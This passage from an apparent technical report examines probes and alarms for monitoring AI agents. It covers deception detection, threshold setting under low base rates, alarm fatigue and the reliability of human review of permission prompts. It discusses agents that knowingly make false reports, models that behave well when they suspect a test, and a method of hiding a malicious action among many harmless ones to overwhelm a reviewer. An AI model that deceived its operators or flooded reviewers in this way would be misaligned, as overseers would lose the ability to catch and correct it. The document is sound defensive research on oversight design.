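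However, the best direction for steering is often a poor detector. In Luikham's experiments, the most effective steering directions came from the last token before the reply, where the probe for unprompted deception performed little better than chance. Bajwa and Poesio studied three behaviours in a smaller Llama model, and for each one the best detection method differed from the best steering method. The best layer for steering could also be well before the best layer for detection.

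An indicator only has to detect a state, so a probe may give accurate readings even if it can't be used to steer the agent's behaviour. Steering matters when the label makes a causal claim. The label "Test awareness present" requires evidence that the probe detects test awareness, while "Behaving well because it suspects a test" also requires evidence that removing the suspicion changes the behaviour.

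### What an R² of 0.90 establishes

Karny and colleagues tested their trait scores against the ten levels requested in system prompts and found a close match, with an R² of at least 0.90. Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the prompts. Their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average, so the prompts roughly matched the trait levels they were meant to request.

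This test compares the score with an instruction. The indicator light at Three Mile Island also matched the command to close the valve, but the valve was stuck open. The score is taken at the token just before the reply, soon after the network has processed a description of how empathetic or sycophantic to be, so it may partly reflect that description. An operator needs to know about traits that nobody requested, which this test does not cover.

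The requested levels also covered the whole scale, which makes a high R² easier to achieve. Suppose the score equals the true level plus random error. Ten equally common levels have a variance of 8.25, so an R² of 0.90 implies an error variance of about 0.92, or a typical error of nearly one level. If real conversations only drift between levels 4, 5 and 6, which have a variance of 0.67, the same error reduces R² to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.92) = 0.42. So a score that easily distinguishes a cruel chatbot from a kind one could still be a poor guide to gradual drift.

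Karny and colleagues ran a second test that came closer to unprompted behaviour. They simulated conversations in which the user's messages, not the system prompt, were written to elicit each trait. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Perhaps the messages did not make Llama much more sycophantic, or perhaps the score barely rises when Llama is sycophantic without a system prompt telling it to be. The test measured only the scores, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

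In the user study, the empathy score contradicted one participant's impression of the chatbot and matched another's. The first participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating, while its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, but the score could have been wrong, especially since zero is not necessarily halfway between empathetic and unempathetic. The second participant, who saw only the score from the start of the conversation, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and the hidden score averaged −0.51 over nine later turns.

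A better test would collect ordinary conversations without trait instructions, have people rate the replies without seeing the scores, and compare their ratings with the scores. Until someone does this, "Empathy: 0.67" is best understood as similarity to activations from conversations where a prompt requested empathy.

### Are probes ready for this?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in its December 2025 post that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards methods it could test on practical tasks. The team saw real but partial progress. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Henry quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments, long reasoning and agents. An agent's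 operator supervises behaviour of this kind.

Kramár and colleagues work at the same company, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini. The two positions are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. A request for help with a cyberattack is a fairly well-defined target, with labelled examples and a language model available for uncertain cases. Explaining why an agent took its fortieth step is much harder. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better on Claude Sonnet than more complex methods.

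Part of the December 2025 judgement is now out of date. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues had tested probes on models with hidden goals and found the probes ineffective. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of those models and got good results on most of them by using more data and larger probes. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at their largest training set. Hollinsworth and colleagues now recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills. They also warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice, and that a probe may detect nothing while a harmful persona is inactive.

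The evidence therefore supports showing operators readings of specific states, tested on long runs of the same agent, with a closer check when a reading is high, but it does not support relying on low readings from a general "honesty" dial.

### Admitting a reading to the display

Every reading needs a visible "not valid here" state that looks different from a low value. Software can detect many of the conditions that make a reading invalid, such as a run longer than any in the tests, a change the provider has made to the model, or a smaller subagent doing the work. The display should give the reason and keep showing the last valid value, for example "Deception reading not valid: run longer than any tested. Last valid reading, 14:05: high." On flight 447, a message like this might have kept the stall visible to the pilots after the warning stopped.

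But if a reading is sometimes marked "not valid here", people also trust it more when the mark is absent. On flight 447, the bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times, and their return could suggest that the guidance was sound. The software should therefore show "not valid here" whenever it cannot confirm that current conditions match those in which the reading was tested. This check will still miss some problems, such as a change of persona, so the label should mention them.

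Before a reading goes on the display, the designer should be able to confirm each of the following:

1. The label names what the tests measured, such as "resembles known false reports" instead of "lying".
2. The reading distinguishes matched examples that have the same wording and topic but differ in the state.
3. The tests include cases where the state arose without an instruction, and people or records independent of the reading supplied the labels.
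4. Someone has tested it on complete runs of this agent, with separate error rates for long runs, unusual tasks and harmless work that resembles the problem.
5. The threshold comes from different data than the reported error rates.
6. It does better than a check of the action log or a direct question to the model.
7. If the label says that the state causes a behaviour, steering or ablation changes that behaviour more than random directions do.
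8. The designer has written down the conditions under which the reading is valid, and the software shows "not valid here" outside them.

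## Setting an alarm threshold for rare states

Once a reading passes these checks, the designer has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. When the dangerous state is rare, even an accurate probe can produce alarms that are nearly all false.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a company runs 20,000 agent sessions a day, and in one of every 2,000 the agent knowingly reports something false to its operator. Each day then has 10 dangerous sessions and 19,990 harmless ones. An alarm in a dangerous session is a hit, and a dangerous session with no alarm is a miss. An alarm in a harmless session is a false alarm.

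Dangerous sessions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Signal detection theory models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of session. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. Reducing both requires a probe that moves the curves further apart.

The table shows one probe at rising thresholds. It assumes that the probe's scores form bell curves of equal width with centres 3.6 standard deviations apart. Real scores are likely to be less tidy.

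| False alarm rate | Dangerous sessions caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 1,999 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 20 | 26% |
| 0.028% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 70% |

### The base-rate calculation

Catching 90% of dangerous sessions with a 1% false alarm rate sounds like a good alarm. But the 90% applies to 10 sessions and the 1% to 19,990, so an average day brings 9 true alarms and 200 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value:

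PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

If b is the base rate (how common the state is), h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). With b = 0.0005, h = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this is 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995) = 0.043, or about 4%.

For half the alarms to be true at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one harmless session in 2,200. Raising the threshold on the probe in the table could make half its alarms true, but the probe would then miss more than four of the 10 dangerous sessions. Keeping the 90% hit rate as well would require curves 4.6 standard deviations apart.

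The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous sessions, which is usually a guess. With the same probe, 31% of alarms would be true if one session in 200 were dangerous, but only 0.4% if one in 20,000 were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting this share across a plausible range of base rates.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

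The probe in the table has an AUROC of about 0.995 in every row, including the one with 1,999 false alarms a day. A change in the base rate would not alter the AUROC. AUROC also measures performance across every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but this company could only use a tiny range at the low end.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors that read an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. For one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, 7.6% of alerts would be true if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, but only 0.4% would be true if they had hijacked 0.1%. They also audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. If half the samples in a test set were dangerous,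 99% of the alarms from the probe in the example would be true.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, the share of alerts that are true could be anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of these two kinds of harmless runs.

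The threshold can matter a lot even when the AUROC is nearly perfect. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* describes a model for warning hospital staff that a patient is getting out of bed, with an AUROC of 0.998. Raising its threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, but also lowered the share of bed exits it caught from 94.1% to 87.0%.

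### Error rates of published deception probes

The probe in the example is close to a real one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and matched the original results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. The deceptive replies came from role-playing scenarios that give the model's character a reason to lie. The false alarm rate was measured on different data, 1,000 ordinary, non-deceptive chats from the Alpaca dataset. At these rates the company would get 8.7 true alarms and 200 false ones a day, so again about 4% of alarms would be true.

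An agent's harmless work may set off more alarms than ordinary chats do, and the same paper's results give a rough idea of how many more. Its probe for a smaller model, Qwen3 VL 8B, caught 90.1% of the deceptive role-plays at a 1% false alarm rate, but its AUROC on the role-plays was only 0.817. The 1% presumably refers to ordinary chats here too, because a 90.1% hit rate with 1% false alarms on the role-plays would imply an AUROC of at least 0.901 × 0.99 = 0.89. By the same calculation, an AUROC of 0.817 means the alarm went off on at least 9% of the honest role-play replies. If all the company's harmless sessions resembled those replies, it would get more than 1,800 false alarms a day.

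The hit rate also depends heavily on the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at one fixed threshold. The probe caught 99% of lies the model told about itself under instruction, 10% of its denials that it knew the user's gender, and none of its denials that it knew how to do something hazardous. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On the dataset where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

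*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the company's situation. The researchers ran agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and a language model judged whether each agent's reports matched what the agent had done. They then fed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on its activations to detect false claims, with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained false claims. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37. The activations came from GLM, so the test does not show what the Gemini agents themselves represented.

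None of these tests is large enough to show that a probe's false alarm rate is low enough for detecting a rare state. If a probe raises no alarms in n harmless sessions, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.045% therefore takes almost 6,700 harmless sessions without an alarm, whereas 1,000 chats can show at best that it is below 0.3%. The hit rates are uncertain for another reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

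### Adding a second check

A second check can examine only the sessions that the probe flags. Suppose it passes 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 8.6 of the 9 true alarms and about 10 of the 200 false ones then reach the operator, so 46% of the alarms the operator sees are true. However, the two checks together miss about 1.5 dangerous sessions a day, compared with 1 for the probe alone.

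*Agentic Security* (2026) does this calculation with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is dangerous are 1 to 1,999. An alarm from the probe multiplies these odds by its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, 0.90/0.01 = 90. An alarm from the second check multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds are then 1,710 to 1,999, a 46% probability that the session is dangerous. To reach even odds, the product of the two ratios would have to be about 2,000.

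Anthropic researchers built a system of this kind to catch attempts to get dangerous weapons information out of Claude (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. The first can have a low threshold because it doesn't block anything by itself, and in one version it sent on about 10% of traffic. The final version of the system uses a linear probe as its first stage. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At 20,000 sessions a day, those rates would mean 10 daily flags instead of 76. The rates count both true and false flags, so the share that were true can't be calculated from them.

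### When both checks fail on the same sessions

The 46% figure depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the probe flags fiction as deception, and the second check is a language model that does the same, far more than 5% of the false alarms will get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks are wrong together. Applied to false alarms, it is

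f₁₂ = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the false alarm rates of the two checks on harmless sessions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Here f₁ is 1% and f₂ is 5%. The second check still passes 8.6 true alarms in every row of the table.

| Errors of the two checks | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 46% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 53 | 14% |
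| Correlation of 0.28 | 131 | 6% |
| Second check repeats every false alarm | 200 | 4% |

A correlation of 0.28 is realistic for some pairs of checks. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same factual claims. The average correlation was 0.28 between the errors of probes on different models and 0.25 between the errors in the models' text answers. Judging facts is a different task from detecting a deceptive agent, so the 6% is only an illustration, but it suggests that a modest correlation can remove most of the benefit.

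Using a model from another developer may not solve this. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the errors of better checkers may overlap more.

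Different detectors do not always raise the same false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched security logs for signs of an attack and raised 37 distinct false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that an activation monitor combined with a hand-written rule raised no false alarms, and attributes this to their errors being unrelated. But the rule alone also raised none, so the result is weak evidence for combining them.

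The safest second check uses information the probe doesn't, such as the action log. Asking the same model again with a different prompt may add little, and *Agentic Security* calls that arrangement "one detector with extra latency". For claims that no log covers, the designer can measure how often the two checks make the same mistake by running the second check on several hundred of the probe's false alarms and counting how many it also flags.

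### Choosing the threshold by its costs

An alarm that is true 4% of the time can still be worth having. If p is the probability that a session is dangerous, an alarm pays off when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, this holds whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The best threshold depends on the sessions near it. In the first table, lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% loses 2 true alarms and removes 180 false ones. If missing a true alarm is 50 times as bad as raising a false one, the 2 lost alarms are as bad as 100 false ones, so the higher threshold is better. At 500 to 1, they are as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the company should stay at 1%. At 5 to 1, the best of the five settings is 0.028%. These calculations treat every false alarm as equally bad, which ignores alert fatigue.

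Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used similar penalties for a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The penalty was 50 for letting through a forbidden action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe one. On 125 hand-labelled actions, stopping almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, and catching every dangerous action meant stopping nearly all the safe ones too. But Turan had chosen hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. In ordinary work, where most actions are safe, the same penalties would favour a much higher threshold.

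Kramár and colleagues appear to have had the opposite priority when they set thresholds for their Gemini probes. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. But when attacks are rare, a percentage point of false alarms covers far more prompts than a percentage point of misses. If one prompt in 2,000 were an attack, their weighting would make one miss count as much as 200 false alarms.

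### Checking every step

In the example, each session has only one chance to set off a false alarm. But an agent's display may take a reading at every step, and the runs in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 16 turns. If each of 16 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The company would have false alarms in about 3,000 sessions a day. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per session, the rate per step would have to be about 0.06%.

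Steps in a real session are not independent, because whatever confuses the probe at one step is often still there at the next. The designer should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each of many complete harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that flags a run if any step looks suspicious. With Llama 3.3 70B as its model, it caught 90% of hijacked runs on one benchmark but also flagged 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would come from a hijacked run.

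Showing operators more states also adds alarms. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated warnings for nine symptoms, each with a 10% alarm rate, and found that at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. The researchers tried two ways to bring the total down to 10%. Dividing the total equally gave each symptom an alarm rate of only 1.11%. Using one risk threshold for all nine produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea, because their predicted risk never reached it. For an agent, a single threshold could likewise produce no alarms for the rarest state, which may also be the most harmful.

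Checking less often can make alarms more informative. Suppose only 1,000 of the 20,000 sessions reach an irreversible action, and these include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Checking just before that action would give about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 42% of alarms would be true with the same probe. The other two dangerous sessions would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if they can do little harm.

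### Graded warnings

An on-off alarm treats a score just over the threshold the same as one far above it. In the first table, the 1% threshold produces about 209 alarms a day. Between 6 and 7 of them have scores above the 0.01% threshold, and 70% of those are true. Of the other 202 or so, only 2% are true. An operator who gets the same signal for all 209 cannot tell which ones to check first.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Sorkin and his colleagues proposed likelihood alarm displays, which show how likely the danger is. Here, the highest scores could interrupt the operator. The 202 lower scores could trigger the second check and appear only as a mark beside the agent's name.

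The evidence for graded warnings comes mostly from driving. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage alerts and responded inappropriately to fewer needless warnings. The drivers were distracted and the hazard was a braking car ahead, so the benefit may be smaller when people are paying attention or the danger is more ambiguous. An operator with 20 agents is probably more like the distracted drivers.

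Graded warnings are useful when the operator has time to respond differently to each grade, such as by reading the log after a weak warning and pausing the agent after a strong one. They add little if the response is always the same, or if the action finishes before the operator can respond, as the PocketOS deletion did in nine seconds. An interlock needs a single threshold because it either blocks the command or lets it run.

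The scores also have to be suitable for grading. The bed-exit model put nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a middle grade would rarely have appeared. A label such as "likely" should be based on the share of alarms in that band that testers found to be true, adjusted to the base rate in real use. For the highest band, testers may have very few cases from which to measure that share. At the rates in the table, the company would need about three weeks to collect 100 true alarms in that band, and longer if some went unconfirmed.

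## Keeping alarms within what operators can handle

The company's probe raises about 209 alarms a day, and a second check with independent errors would cut that to about 19. Neither number measures whether anybody will act on the alarms. When people learn that an alarm is usually false, they respond to it less often and more slowly, even when it is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

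Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. Most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so when 25% were true, they answered about a quarter of them. If operators did the same when 4% of alarms were true, they would answer about nine of the 209 each day. Unless they could tell true alarms from false ones, they would answer a true one only every two or three days. This estimate extrapolates far below the range the experiment tested, but it shows how operators could miss most of the true alarms from a probe with a 90% hit rate.

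### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on it. Operators comply when they act because the alarm sounds, and rely on it when they take no action because it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed dangers to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. An operator who gets too many deception alarms may therefore dismiss them and also go back to reading transcripts by hand, in which case the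 alarm saves no attention.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies and fitted a line relating people's performance to the reliability of a diagnostic aid. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when they had a second task, as an operator with several agents usually does.

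The 70% figure is the share of the aid's judgments that are right, which makes it easy to misapply to rare events. By that measure, the company's probe is 99% reliable, because it correctly raises no alarm in 19,790 harmless sessions, but a probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.95% reliable. For rare states, the share of alarms that are true is closer to what the operator experiences, and the review gives no minimum for it.

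Frequent false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined nearly 500 alerts from actual operations, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert. They can check an alert against their radar display, and operators need a similar way to check an alarm about an agent. An alarm that reads "Agent reported all tests passing; log shows two failures" takes seconds to check, while one that reads only "Possible false report" leaves the operator to search a transcript.

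### Alarm limits in industrial plants

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of disturbances in the plant. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That was too many to read, let alone to decide which ones mattered.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, followed. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a message that requires no response is not an alarm, even if it looks important.

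The table gives EEMUA 191's benchmarks for the average alarm rate per operator in steady operation. The last column adds the daily workload if every alarm took ten minutes to investigate.

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA 191's assessment | Work per day at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over 240 hours |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 120 hours |
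| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 48 hours |
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Under 24 hours |

The company's 209 alarms a day come to one every seven minutes, which would be manageable in a refinery. ISA-18.2 treats about 150 a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. But a plant operator can often respond by adjusting a valve or starting a pump, whereas an operator who suspects an agent of lying has to find out what it did. The plant limits therefore can't be applied to agents without allowing for how long each response takes.

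Average alarm rates also hide bursts. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and Milford Haven's operators received alarms at about 25 times that rate. Agents could produce floods too, since one failed service can disrupt every agent that uses it.

### Alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

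An alarm can also be accurate and still need no action, such as when a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 99% on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift could explain part of the delay.

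On-screen warnings show a similar pattern. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same consultation, and that repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. An agent's display that raises the same alarm at every step would have the same problem.

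Hospitals have had some success in removing alarms. *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a Boston cardiac unit that changed its default limits and silenced alarms that staff did not act on. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the unit reported no harm from missed events. This before-and-after comparison of one unit was too small to rule out rare harm.

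Better evidence on responses comes from drug interaction warnings. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same underlying list of interactions. The first interrupted doctors for every interaction. The second interrupted them only for the more serious ones and displayed the rest without interrupting. Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the second hospital and 10% at the first. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% at the second and 34% at the first, but the second hospital's software did not let doctors proceed with those orders, so the 100% reflects that block more than doctors' attention to the warnings. Neither study was a randomised trial.

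### What people do with permission prompts

Most interruptions to operators of coding agents are permission prompts. These prompts are like alarms that go off whether or not there is any sign of danger, so nearly all of them concern harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts and called the resulting inattention approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

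A 97% approval rate would be appropriate if 97% of the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but a plan sets out a whole piece of work, and users may reject it because it isn't what they wanted. We therefore can't tell from these two rates how many dangerous commands people miss.

Anthropic tested that directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

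The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was using the study to justify a new default for its product. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the command early. Even so, just 17% of the people who had seen few prompts caught the command, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. A raw shell command may be hard to judge even for someone who isn't tired.

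Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%, so sending them the commands it allowed would have added very little here.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

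### How supervision changes with experience

Operators can approve fewer individual actions without supervising less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops, and typically lasted 45 seconds.

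Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The stated reasons for interrupting favour the sceptical reading. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These reasons are largely about getting work done, so a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action.

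The agent can also ask for attention itself. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions add to the operator's load, but they give the operator a decision to make. For example, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between two approaches.

### When more escalation makes oversight less safe

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions can mean catching fewer dangerous ones. Turan models this with a reviewer whose reliability r falls with the number of reviews ℓ already done:

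r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

A guard then decides which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer. If the guard sends few, it lets dangerous actions through itself, but sending many tires the reviewer, who then lets them through. The table compares the best escalation rate with sending every action.

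| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation. The actions and the guard's risk scores are real, but no person reviewed anything, and moderate escalation comes out safest because the simulation assumes that the reviewer tires in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with people. The best escalation rates would also be too high for ordinary work, where most actions are safe, and the formula doesn't account for recovery after a break.

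Anthropic's experiment offers a rough human comparison with Turan's model. Its testers got worse as prompts accumulated, as Turan assumed, but they caught only 17% of dangers at the start, whereas the model's fresh reviewer catches all of them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the operator catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Prompting for every action would catch 0.8 dangerous actions on average. Prompting for only 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, would catch about 1.4. Fewer prompts catch more dangerous actions, but both approaches miss most of them and are much worse than blocking them automatically.

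An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions turns 50 harmless actions into 44 reviews. A reviewer who can handle only 25 then misses the malicious action about 40% of the time. A guard that escalates 26% produces only 13 reviews, and the attack fails. The attack starts to work against this guard only after about 100 harmless actions, when the reviews exceed 25. Operators should therefore treat a sudden burst of low-grade alarms as a possible attack.

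### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the argument beyond a single session in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight needs attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent that does the work gives them fewer chances to do so. The operator becomes a passive monitor who must still recognise the rare failure and take over. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle.

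They also describe how the damage could affect the agent itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later operators even less careful.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the operator has to keep in mind. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that no interface can make up for an operator's lack of expertise or for too many hours on duty. It therefore recommends breaks, rotation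 and regular practice at doing the work without AI, as well as changes to the software.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Evidence from Anthropic's testers supports the claim that attention fails during a session. The paper's evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with a language model. Nobody has yet followed agent operators long enough to measure how much skill they lose. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, but the paper reports no observations of it.

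### Showing less of the process

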